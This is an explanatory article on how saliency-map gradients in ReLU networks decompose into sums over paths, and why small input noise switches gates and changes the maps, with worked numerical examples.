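# How neural network gradients decompose into paths, and why small input noise changes saliency maps

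## What does a saliency map compute?

A saliency map records how strongly each feature of an input affects one output of a neural network. Each number in the map is the partial derivative of that output with respect to one feature. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values, and people usually view the map as a second image, in which bright pixels are those where a small change would change the classifier's score a lot. Saliency maps are the simplest kind of attribution, which is any assignment of scores to the input features of a single prediction. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) counts them among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers and lists noise and instability among their common faults. Both the method's appeal and its faults come from how the derivatives propagate through the network.

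### The network and its score

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each unit in a layer takes the outputs $a_i$ of the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the results to a constant, the bias:

$$z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, a_i + b_j .$$

This sum $z_j$ is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies an activation function to it and hands the result to the next layer. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU,

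$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z),$$

which passes a positive pre-activation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without some such bend between the weighted sums, the whole network would collapse into one big weighted sum. Convolutional networks, long the standard kind for images, do the same arithmetic, except that each unit looks at a small patch of the layer before and shares its weights with its neighbours. Training sets the weights and biases. After that they stay fixed, and only the input varies.

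The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the class score $S_c(x)$. A final step called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_k e^{S_k}$. Saliency maps normally explain the score, before this conversion. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, gave a reason while working on a neighbouring problem, the synthesis of an image that maximises a class: the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall. The calculus points the same way. The derivative of the probability is

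$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial x_i} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k P_k \frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

which mixes in every other class and shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain.

### One derivative per feature

The saliency map of class $c$ at input $x$ is the vector of partial derivatives of the class score:

$$M_c(x) = \left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_n}\right).$$

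For a linear model, the map is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. For a deep network, the map holds the coefficients $M_c(x)$ of the linear function that approximates the network near a given input $x$: $S_c(x+\delta) \approx S_c(x) + M_c(x)\cdot\delta$.

Before gradients were used to explain deep networks, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* to explain a single classification by the gradient of the class probability. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the probability, and the size shows by how much. They worked with Gaussian processes, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour rules. Where a classifier had no usable gradient, they fitted a smooth approximation to it and differentiated that. One of their examples separates *Iris versicolor* from two other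 species. The gradients for *Iris setosa* indicate that its petals are too small for *versicolor*, and those for *Iris virginica* that its petals are too large. Averaging over the whole data set could cancel out these opposite effects. They also applied the method to drug discovery, where the gradients agreed with what chemists knew about toxic parts of molecules.

Simonyan and colleagues extended the method to deep convolutional networks and photographs. They trained their network on 1.2 million images labelled with 1,000 classes. To display a map, they took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest value across the colour channels at each pixel. They also used the maps to locate objects, with 46.4% error in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their training labels gave only the class of each image, whereas the winner, which had 29.9% error, also trained on object positions.

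Taking the absolute value of the gradient is a display choice that discards the sign. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left the unsigned map out of their comparison of methods because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. But the sign can be hard to use on photographs. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, though both are balls. They found unsigned maps clearer on ImageNet, but the sign is meaningful for handwritten digits, which are always white on black.

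Medicine is one large area of use. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of medical-image models, and 37 of the studies used attributions. Of the 101 uses of a method, 45 were gradient-based. Most of those were descendants of the plain saliency map, which appeared only five times; Grad-CAM, a coarser heatmap built from gradients at a late layer, appeared 20 times. It is less clear how much the maps help. In one of the studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding SmoothGrad maps, which average the saliency maps of noisy copies of the image, raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

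Biologists use saliency maps to generate hypotheses. Karshenas, Röschinger and Garcia (2026), in *Predictive modeling of gene expression and localization of DNA binding site*, trained 95 networks to predict gene activity in the bacterium *E. coli* from stretches of DNA, then differentiated each network's error measure with respect to every letter of the sequence and averaged over many variants. Peaks in the averaged maps marked 172 binding sites, and the team treats the 73 new ones as candidates for experiments. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) also uses gradients, to show which words of a prompt push a language model towards a "high" or a "low" risk rating.

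### The chain rule, with numbers

A network is a chain of simple functions, and the chain rule gives the derivative of such a chain as the product of the derivatives of its links. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden ReLU unit and one output:

$$z = 2x_1 - x_2 - 1, \qquad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \qquad S = 3h .$$

At the input $(1,\ 0.5)$ the pre-activation is $0.5$, so $h = 0.5$ and $S = 1.5$. To find the saliency map, start at the output and work back. The score changes three times as fast as $h$. Because $z$ is positive, $h$ changes exactly as fast as $z$. And $z$ changes by $2$ for each unit of $x_1$ and by $-1$ for each unit of $x_2$. Multiplying along the way,

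$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} = 3 \cdot 1 \cdot 2 = 6, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2} = 3 \cdot 1 \cdot (-1) = -3 .$$

A direct check agrees: raising $x_1$ from $1$ to $1.01$ raises $S$ from $1.5$ to $1.56$.

At the input $(0.5,\ 0.5)$ the weights are the same, but the pre-activation is $-0.5$. The ReLU outputs zero and still does if $z$ changes slightly, so the middle factor is $0$ and the map is $(0, 0)$. The middle factor is the unit's gate, which is the derivative of its activation function at the current input. For a ReLU, the gate is $1$ when the pre-activation is positive (the unit is on) and $0$ when it is negative (the unit is off). The derivative does not exist at zero, and the usual convention is to count the unit as off there. Smooth activation functions also have gates, whose values need not be $0$ or $1$.

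Backpropagation applies the same rule to a network of any size. Write $\delta_j$ for the derivative of the score with respect to the pre-activation of unit $j$, and $g_j$ for the unit's gate. Then

$$\delta_j = g_j \sum_k w_{kj}\, \delta_k ,$$

where $k$ runs over the units that $j$ feeds. Each unit collects the backward signals from the layer above, weights them, adds them up, and multiplies the total by its gate. At the bottom, $\partial S_c/\partial x_i = \sum_j w_{ji}\,\delta_j$. Because the procedure finishes one layer before it starts the next, it never computes the same piece twice. Multiplied out in full, as Ancona and colleagues write it, the result is a sum over all the paths that lead from the input feature to the output.

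Training uses this same method to find how the error depends on the weights. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025), a study of a machine-learned weather model, describes how saliency instead holds the weights fixed and continues the derivative back to the input. Forecasters were doing the same calculation on a different kind of model long before. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that adjoint models in conventional weather prediction carry the sensitivity of one forecast quantity back to the initial conditions. Saliency is attractive because one forward and one backward pass yield the derivative for every pixel at once, whereas methods that cover up parts of an image and rerun the network can take hours for a single image, according to Ancona and colleagues.

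Many image networks contain a second kind of gate, the max-pooling unit, which outputs the largest value in a small group of units. If the group's values are $0.2$, $0.9$, $0.4$ and $0.1$, the output is $0.9$, and slightly changing any of the other three values doesn't affect it. The derivative is therefore $1$ for the largest input and $0$ for the rest. While a ReLU can block the backward signal, max pooling always passes all of it to the largest input.

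### Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients

Heatmaps that look alike can display different quantities, and three of them are easy to confuse.

The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount:

$$\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the feature's value, as a first estimate of what the feature contributes compared with a value of zero:

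$$x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} .$$

Integrated gradients averages the rate along the straight line from a chosen baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the input, and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from the baseline:

$$(x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduces integrated gradients and proves that the method's scores add up to the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

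The answers differ for the small network above. On the line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1,\ 0.5)$, the hidden unit is off for the first two thirds and on for the last third, so the average gradient is a third of $(6, -3)$.

| Quantity | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

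The score rises by $1.5$ from the baseline to the input, and only the integrated gradients attributions add up to that. Gradient times input gives too large a total because it leaves out the bias of $-1$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) restricts the exact sum for gradient times input to linear models. This is slightly too strict, because the sum is also exact for ReLU networks without biases.

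Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and the other two global, and illustrate the difference with an investor whose capital in ten years will be $1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The gradient is $1.05$ for the first investment and $10$ for the second, so an extra coin would earn more in the second. But if the investor has put $100$ into the first and $1$ into the second, multiplying each gradient by its input shows that the first supplies $105$ of the final sum and the second only $10$. Multiplying by the input has a drawback for images. Smilkov and colleagues observe that if black has the value $0$, a black ball can never light up in the map, however much the classification depends on it.

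### A zero that misleads

Since the gradient describes an infinitesimal change, it can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-unit example,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x).$$

The function rises from $0$ at $x = 0$ to $1$ at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the output is $1$, all of it due to the change in $x$ from $0$. Yet the pre-activation is $1 - 2 = -1$, so the gate is off and both the gradient and gradient times input are zero. Integrated gradients from the baseline $0$ gives $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the full change in output, because the slope is $1$ over half of the path from $0$ to $2$.

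An input can affect a network's output and still have a zero gradient, which is called saturation. Shrikumar and colleagues give an example with two inputs. Moving both from $0$ to $-1$ lowers the output from $0.5$ to $0.1$, but both gradients are zero at the end point. These gradients are correct, because a slight change to either input there leaves the output the same. The network may therefore have used a pixel that is dark in the saliency map.

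### Two images, two maps

Saturation concerns a single input. Another problem is that two nearly identical inputs can have very different saliency maps. Smilkov and colleagues took a photograph, drew one sample of random noise with a standard deviation of $0.01$, and added it gradually while tracking the derivatives for a single pixel. To a person, the last image looks the same as the first, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal, even as a fraction of the largest entry in the map. Later attribution methods also have this problem. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports that, in a detector of AI-generated pictures, noise of $0.03$ reorders the importance of pixels almost arbitrarily for integrated gradients and two relatives of Grad-CAM.

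Two images can look identical and receive the same classification but have visibly different saliency maps. In a network of weighted sums, ReLUs and max pooling, the derivative of the class score depends only on the weights and the gates. The weights are the same for both images, so any difference between their maps must come from the gates.

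## How does the derivative split into a sum over paths?

The derivative that backpropagation computes expands into a sum of terms, each with one factor made up of weights and another made up of gates.

### From matrices to paths

Take a network with two hidden layers and one output $f$. Let $W_1$, $W_2$ and $W_3$ be its matrices of weights and $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ its biases. The network computes

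$$z = W_1 x + c_1, \quad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z), \quad u = W_2 a + c_2, \quad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(u), \quad f = W_3 b + c_3 .$$

A ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by its own gate, so the whole first layer of ReLUs amounts to $a = D_1 z$, where $D_1$ is a diagonal matrix with the layer's gates on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Likewise $b = D_2 u$. Substituting one line into the next gives

$$f = W_3 D_2 \big( W_2 D_1 ( W_1 x + c_1 ) + c_2 \big) + c_3 .$$

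This would be an ordinary linear formula if $D_1$ and $D_2$ did not depend on $x$ themselves. They depend on it only in jumps, however. Unless some pre-activation is exactly zero, a small enough change of $x$ leaves every gate as it was, so the two matrices count as constants when one differentiates:

$$\nabla f = W_3\, D_2\, W_2\, D_1\, W_1 .$$

Next, write out the entry for feature $x_i$. A product of matrices sums over all the indices in between. The diagonal matrices add no indices of their own, because they connect each unit only to itself. That leaves one index $j$ for the first hidden layer and one index $k$ for the second:

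$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} w^{(3)}_{k}\, g^{(2)}_{k}\, w^{(2)}_{kj}\, g^{(1)}_{j}\, w^{(1)}_{ji} .$$

Each choice of $j$ and $k$ picks out one route through the network, from $x_i$ to unit $j$, then to unit $k$, then to the output. Such a route is a path. The five factors are plain numbers, so their order does not matter, and the weights can stand together:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j,k} \underbrace{\big(w^{(3)}_{k} w^{(2)}_{kj} w^{(1)}_{ji}\big)}_{\text{path weight}} \; \underbrace{\big(g^{(2)}_{k} g^{(1)}_{j}\big)}_{\text{path indicator}} .$$

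More layers add more indices and more factors but change nothing else. For a network of any depth,

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{p \,:\, x_i \to f} W_p\, \Gamma_p(x),$$

where $W_p$ is the product of the weights along path $p$ and $\Gamma_p(x)$ is the product of the gates along it. The path indicator $\Gamma_p(x)$ is $1$ if every unit on the path is on, and a single unit that is off makes it $0$. The path weights do not depend on the input, which decides only which of them enter the sum.

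These path weights don't include the biases, which affect the map only by helping determine which units are on. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, consider this a defect of gradient maps. In a network with one hidden unit, changing the output bias by any amount, or the hidden bias by a small amount, changes the output but not the gradient.

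### A network with eight paths

A network with two inputs and two hidden layers of two units each is small enough to work through by hand:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad a = \mathrm{ReLU}(z),$$
$$u_1 = a_1 + 2a_2, \qquad u_2 = -a_1 + 3a_2 + 2, \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(u),$$
$$f = 2b_1 + b_2 .$$

At the input $x = (1,\ 0.95)$ the first layer gives $z_1 = 1.95$ and $z_2 = 0.05$. Both are positive, so $a = (1.95,\ 0.05)$. The second layer gives $u_1 = 1.95 + 0.10 = 2.05$ and $u_2 = -1.95 + 0.15 + 2 = 0.20$, again both positive. The output is $f = 4.10 + 0.20 = 4.30$. All four gates are on, so $D_1$ and $D_2$ are identity matrices and

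$$\nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each input has four paths to the output, because each of the two hidden layers has two units. The path from $x_1$ through $a_2$ and $b_1$, for example, has weight $1 \cdot 2 \cdot 2 = 4$.

| Path | From $x_1$ | From $x_2$ |
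|---|---|---|
| through $a_1$ and $b_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| through $a_1$ and $b_2$ | −1 | −1 |
| through $a_2$ and $b_1$ | 4 | −4 |
| through $a_2$ and $b_2$ | 3 | −3 |
| Sum, with all gates on | 8 | −6 |

The unit $a_2$ outputs only $0.05$, yet the paths through it contribute $7$ of the $8$ in the first column and $-7$ in the second. A gate depends only on whether the pre-activation is above zero, so a unit that is barely on passes the derivative in full, just as a strongly active one does.

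Each entry of the map is also a sum in which paths can partly or fully cancel. The $-6$, for example, is the sum of $2$ and $-8$. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one input has two paths to the output, with weights $1$ and $-1$. Where both paths are on, the input's entry in the map is zero. This is correct, since a small change to that input would not change the output. But the entry is zero because the two paths cancel, whereas a saturated unit produces a zero because the path is off. Lim and colleagues take such cancellation as a reason to explain a prediction by selected paths only.

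The path weights also limit the map's entries. For any setting of the gates, the entry for $x_1$ lies between $-1$, the sum of its negative path weights, and $9$, the sum of its positive ones. For $x_2$ the limits are $-8$ and $2$. These limits may not be reachable, because paths do not switch independently. A unit's gate is a factor in every path through that unit, and in this network each hidden unit lies on four of the eight paths.

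### The output as a sum over paths

The output itself splits in the same way, provided that some paths may start at a bias. Multiplying out the nested formula for $f$, rather than its derivative, gives

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \sum_{p\,:\,x_i \to f} W_p\,\Gamma_p(x) \;+\; \sum_{q\,:\,\text{bias} \to f} W_q\,\Gamma_q(x) .$$

The weight $W_q$ of a bias path is the bias times the weights along the path to the output. The path's indicator includes the gate of the unit where the path starts. The output unit's bias is a path with no further steps and is always on.

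The worked network has a single bias path, from the $2$ in $u_2$ through $b_2$, with weight $2 \cdot 1 = 2$. The paths from $x_1$ contribute $8 \cdot 1 = 8$, those from $x_2$ contribute $-6 \cdot 0.95 = -5.70$, and the bias path contributes $2$. The total is $4.30$, which equals the network's output.

The first part of the formula, the sum of gradient times input over all features, equals the output exactly when the contributions of the bias paths add up to zero. This is always true in a network without biases. Srinivas and Fleuret prove this case by noting that such a network satisfies $f(kx) = k f(x)$ for every positive $k$, so doubling the input doubles the output. Differentiating both sides with respect to $k$ and setting $k = 1$ gives $\nabla f(x) \cdot x = f(x)$.

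When a network has biases, gradient times input usually doesn't equal the output. In the worked network it gives $2.30$ instead of $4.30$. In the one-unit network $S = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ it gives $4.5$ instead of $1.5$, and the missing $-3$ is the weight of the path that starts at the bias of $-1$. The gap can depend on the input. At $x = (3,\ 2.9)$ the worked network has $u_2 = -3.6$, so the only bias path, which starts at $b_2$, is inactive. The gradient there is $(6, -2)$, and gradient times input is $6 \cdot 3 - 2 \cdot 2.9 = 12.2$, which is exactly the output.

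Practical networks often contain implicit biases. For example, batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each signal by its average and spread during training, subtracts a stored average when the trained network runs, and this acts as a bias. Srinivas and Fleuret observed that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones. To account for both, they report the bias terms alongside the gradient and call the result the "full gradient". For the worked network, it would consist of the gradient $(8, -6)$ and a bias term of $2$.

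They also prove that a map with one score per feature cannot always recover the output if it depends only on the affine function the network computes where its gates stay fixed. For a network with $n$ inputs, this function has $n$ slopes and one constant, so $n$ scores cannot always carry enough information. Integrated gradients accounts for the full output, so its scores have to vary even where the affine function stays the same. In one of their examples, the function is $3x_1 + x_2$ when both inputs exceed $1$, and $x_1 + 3x_2$ when neither does. From a baseline of zero, integrated gradients scores the two features $(10, 6)$ at the point $(4, 4)$ but $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5, 1.5)$, so the order of importance reverses even though the slopes at the two points are identical.

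Path sums also connect gradient times input with layer-wise relevance propagation, a family of methods that distribute the output score backward, layer by layer. In the simplest version, the z-rule, each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its pre-activation. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, prove that for networks of ReLUs and max pooling, the z-rule gives exactly gradient times input if the biases are treated as extra inputs with the constant value $1$.

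In the worked network, unit $b_1$ receives $4.10$ of the score of $4.30$, and $b_2$ receives $0.20$. Unit $b_1$ passes $3.90$ to $a_1$ and $0.20$ to $a_2$. Unit $b_2$ passes $-1.95$ to $a_1$, $0.15$ to $a_2$ and $2$ to its bias. So $a_1$ has $1.95$ and $a_2$ has $0.35$. The pre-activation of $a_2$ is only $0.05$, the sum of $1$ from $x_1$ and $-0.95$ from $x_2$. Dividing $0.35$ in that proportion gives $7$ to $x_1$ and $-6.65$ to $x_2$. The inputs also receive $1$ and $0.95$ from $a_1$, so their totals are $8$ for $x_1$ and $-5.70$ for $x_2$.

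### Convolution, pooling and skip connections

*A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the path sum beyond fully connected ReLU layers to any network without loops whose units are linear, ReLU or max-pooling units. The proof orders the units so that each comes after all those that feed it. A path that ends at a unit either starts there, at the unit's bias, or adds one connection to a path that ends at one of the unit's inputs. If the formula holds for the inputs, substituting it into the unit's weighted sum shows that it holds for the unit too, and repeating this step for each unit in order extends it to the output. The result covers many common image networks, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and U-Net, but not attention, whose multipliers vary with the input in a different way.

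A convolution is a linear layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. Sliding the two weights $(2, -1)$ along three inputs gives $h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = 2x_2 - x_3$, or as a matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros remove paths, such as any from $x_3$ to $h_1$. The repeated weights make some path weights equal. But the gates are not shared. Each position in the image has its own pre-activation, so $h_1$ can be on while $h_2$ is off. Average pooling is another fixed linear layer, with weight $1/n$ on each of $n$ connections. Batch normalisation at prediction time multiplies by one constant and adds another, so it acts as a weight and a bias.

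Max pooling changes the rule slightly. A ReLU has one gate that applies to every path into the unit, but a max-pooling unit passes only its largest input, so each incoming connection has its own gate. If inputs tie for largest, Gonon and colleagues choose the one that comes first in a fixed order. The path indicator is the product of the ReLU and max-pooling gates along the path, and it is still either $0$ or $1$.

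Skip connections carry a signal past one or more layers and add it back in later. Residual networks consist of many blocks built this way. In a simplified version that Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, analyse, each block adds a weighted layer of ReLUs to its own input, so its derivative is the identity matrix $I$ plus a product $A$ of weights and gates. Two blocks in a row give

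$$(I + A_2)(I + A_1) = I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2 A_1 .$$

The four terms correspond to four groups of paths: those that skip both blocks, those that pass through only the first, those that pass through only the second, and those that pass through both. With $L$ blocks there are $2^L$ such groups, and paths of very different lengths contribute to the same derivative. A path that skips every block passes through no gate, so its indicator is $1$ at every input. In the worked network, a direct connection of weight $5$ from $x_1$ to the output would add $5$ to the first entry of the map at every input.

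### Counting paths without listing them

The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. A network with $L$ hidden layers of $N$ units each has $N^L$ paths from one feature to the output. A network that reads handwritten digits of $28 \times 28$ pixels and has three hidden layers of $500$ units has $500^3 = 125$ million paths per pixel. All $784$ pixels together have 98 billion paths, built from fewer than $900{,}000$ weights. Convolution reduces the number only a little. If each unit feeds a $3 \times 3$ patch in $64$ channels of the next layer, it has $576$ successors, and ten such layers give about $4 \times 10^{27}$ paths from a pixel far from the edge.

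Many of these paths are inactive. If half the units in each layer are on, as Balduzzi and colleagues assume for typical inputs to an untrained network, $(N/2)^L$ paths per feature are active. In the digit network, that is an eighth of the paths, or about 12 billion.

Backpropagation gets the sum without visiting the paths one at a time, because paths share stretches. In the worked network, the two paths from $x_1$ through $a_2$ and the two from $x_2$ through $a_2$ all continue in the same two ways. The backward pass adds up those continuations once. Starting from the output, the signal is $2$ at $u_1$ and $1$ at $u_2$. At $z_1$ it is $1 \cdot 2 + (-1) \cdot 1 = 1$, and at $z_2$ it is $2 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot 1 = 7$. Then

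$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 1 \cdot 1 + 1 \cdot 7 = 8, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = 1 \cdot 1 + (-1) \cdot 7 = -6 .$$

By the distributive law, the backward pass can combine $4 + 3$ into a single $7$ before the calculation reaches the inputs. It needs roughly one multiplication per weight and one per gate, so under a million for the network that reads digits instead of many billions. It yields only the sum, $8$, and not the individual terms $2$, $-1$, $4$ and $3$.

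A similar shortcut gives the sum of the absolute values of the path weights, called the $L^1$ path-norm. Gonon and colleagues show that one forward pass computes it if the network uses the absolute value of every weight and bias, replaces max pooling with addition, and receives an input of all ones. In the worked network, this gives $2$ and $2$ in the first layer, $6$ and $10$ in the second, and $12 + 10 = 22$ at the output. That matches the $20$ from the eight feature paths plus $2$ from the bias path.

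The path-norm limits how fast the output can change. If no feature moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the output of the example network moves by at most $22\varepsilon$. This limits the score but not the map, which can jump however small $\varepsilon$ is. The bound can be very loose because it ignores cancellation between paths and counts every path as on. Gonon and colleagues used the path-norm to bound the error of image classifiers on new data, and for a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, the bound was about 30 orders of magnitude above the observed error.

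### Where the formula comes from

Friedrich Bauer's *Computational Graphs and Rounding Error* (1974) describes the sum over paths for a calculation drawn as a graph, with each operation as a node. To find how a small error in one step affects the result, you multiply the derivatives along each path from that step to the result, then add the products. The rule holds for any differentiable calculation, and researchers in automatic differentiation (the computation of derivatives by program) call it Bauer's formula. In a network of ReLUs, the derivative along each connection is a weight or a gate.

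Balduzzi and colleagues used this special case to study untrained networks. They prove that the derivative with respect to an input is "the sum of the weights of all active paths", and credit the idea to two papers by Balduzzi from 2015 and 2016. An untrained network's weights are random, so the weights of different paths are uncorrelated. Comparing the gradients at two inputs therefore reduces to counting the paths that are active for both.

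Other groups used path weights to study the networks themselves, for instance to ask how far the function a network computes determines its weights. Gonon and colleagues call the list of all path weights the "path-lifting", a name they took from this work. The earlier definitions left out pooling, and some also left out skip connections or biases.

The explicit split into two factors comes from research on explanations. In *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) split each path's product into a constant factor, from the linear layers, and an input-dependent factor, from everything else. They call these the path-weight and the path-indicator function, and use them to analyse saliency maps of a weather model. They follow Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered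 Gradients in Explanations*, whose method for smoothing saliency maps acts only on the non-linear parts of the network. The path-indicator function need not be $0$ or $1$, because the gates of a smooth activation function can take values in between.

### Different weights, same paths

Two ReLU networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. For example, if all the weights into a hidden unit and its bias are multiplied by a positive number $\lambda$, the unit's output grows by the same factor, and dividing the weights out of the unit by $\lambda$ cancels this change. Every path through the unit gains one factor $\lambda$ and one factor $1/\lambda$, so its path weight stays the same. The unit's gate also stays the same, because the pre-activation keeps its sign. Each term in the sum is a path weight multiplied by the path's gates, so the terms and the saliency map do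 not change.

Setting $\lambda = 10$ for the unit $a_2$ gives $z_2 = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ in the first layer of the worked network and reduces the weights out of $a_2$ from $2$ and $3$ to $0.2$ and $0.3$. The two paths from $x_1$ through $a_2$ still have weights $10 \cdot 0.2 \cdot 2 = 4$ and $10 \cdot 0.3 \cdot 1 = 3$.

Rescaling can change quantities that treat the layers separately, even though the function stays the same. A common way to bound how fast a network's output can change is to sum the absolute values in each row of a weight matrix, take the largest sum, and multiply these largest sums across the layers. For the worked network, this gives $2 \cdot 4 \cdot 3 = 24$ before the rescaling and $20 \cdot 1.3 \cdot 3 = 78$ after it. The absolute weights of the eight feature paths add up to $20$ in both cases. In later work, Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues use a distance based on path weights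 to bound how much a network's output changes when its weights change, as in pruning and quantization.

The number $\lambda$ has to be positive. The functions $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each have a single path of weight $1$, but the first path is on for positive $x$ and the second for negative $x$, so the functions' saliency maps differ at every input except zero. To determine a saliency map, one has to know when each path is on as well as its weight.

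Rescaling changes the size of the pre-activations. At $x = (1,\ 0.95)$, $z_2$ rises from $0.05$ to $0.5$ when $\lambda = 10$. The unit still switches off on the line $x_1 = x_2$, about $0.035$ away from the input in both versions of the network. The tenfold increase in $z_2$ therefore doesn't mean that the input is further from the point where the unit switches off.

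## How does a small change of input switch paths on or off?

In the worked network, swapping the two features of the input $(1,\ 0.95)$ turns off the unit $a_2$. At $(0.95,\ 1)$ the first layer gives $z_1 = 1.95$ as before, but $z_2 = -0.05$, so $a = (1.95,\ 0)$. The second layer gives $u_1 = 1.95$ and $u_2 = -1.95 + 2 = 0.05$, both still positive, and the output is $f = 3.90 + 0.05 = 3.95$.

Only one of the four gates has changed, but that gate is a factor in every path through $a_2$, so half of the eight paths switch off. Each input keeps its two paths through $a_1$, with weights $2$ and $-1$, so the gradient goes from $(8, -6)$ to $(1, 1)$. The output falls by only about 8%, from $4.30$ to $3.95$. Both saliency maps are correct, because a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the output at the first input and raises it at the second.

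### The jump in the gradient

A gate switch is a change of a gate from on to off, or the reverse. To find its effect on the map, separate the paths that pass through unit $j$ from those that avoid it. A path through $j$ has one stretch from the input to the unit and another from the unit to the output. Any first stretch can join any second stretch, so the sum over these paths is a product of two sums, multiplied by the unit's own gate:

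$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \big(\text{paths that avoid } j\big) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\; g_j\; \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} .$$

If unit $j$ switches and the other gates stay as they are, $g_j$ is the only thing in this formula that changes. Taking all the features together,

$$\nabla f_{\text{on}} - \nabla f_{\text{off}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\, \nabla z_j .$$

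For $a_2$, the first factor is the $7$ from the backward pass and the second is $(1, -1)$. The jump is therefore $(7, -7)$, the difference between the two maps. Its length is $7\sqrt2 \approx 9.9$, almost the original map's length of $10$. The formula doesn't include the distance the input moved, so a step that barely crosses the line $x_1 = x_2$ changes the map by as much as the full swap.

When a unit switches on or off, the network's gradient jumps by a multiple of the gradient of the unit's pre-activation, $\nabla z_j$. For a first-layer unit, $\nabla z_j$ is the unit's row of weights, so the switch adds or removes a scaled copy of the pattern the unit responds to. If the first layer is convolutional, that pattern is one small filter at one position in the image. For a unit in a later layer, $\nabla z_j$ is the unit's own saliency map.

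With one hidden layer, a given unit causes the same jump wherever it switches. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, use this fact to describe such networks algebraically when they have no biases and any number of outputs. The jump is then a matrix, the unit's column of outgoing weights times its row of incoming weights. In deeper networks, the jump also depends on which later units are on. Along the line $x_1 = x_2$ in the worked network, $b_2$ is on when the features are between $0$ and $1$, and off when they are larger. When $b_2$ is off, the paths from $a_2$ through $b_2$ no longer count, and the jump shrinks from $7\,(1,-1)$ to $4\,(1,-1)$. If every route from a unit to the output is off, switching the unit does not change the map.

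In the network that reads handwritten digits with three hidden layers of $500$ units, each hidden unit lies on $784 \cdot 500^2 = 196$ million paths. Switching one unit on or off can still change the map only slightly, because the unit is one of $1{,}500$ and its share of the map may be small. In a network of that size, a visible change usually takes many switches, or a few at units with large derivatives.

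### Why the output does not jump

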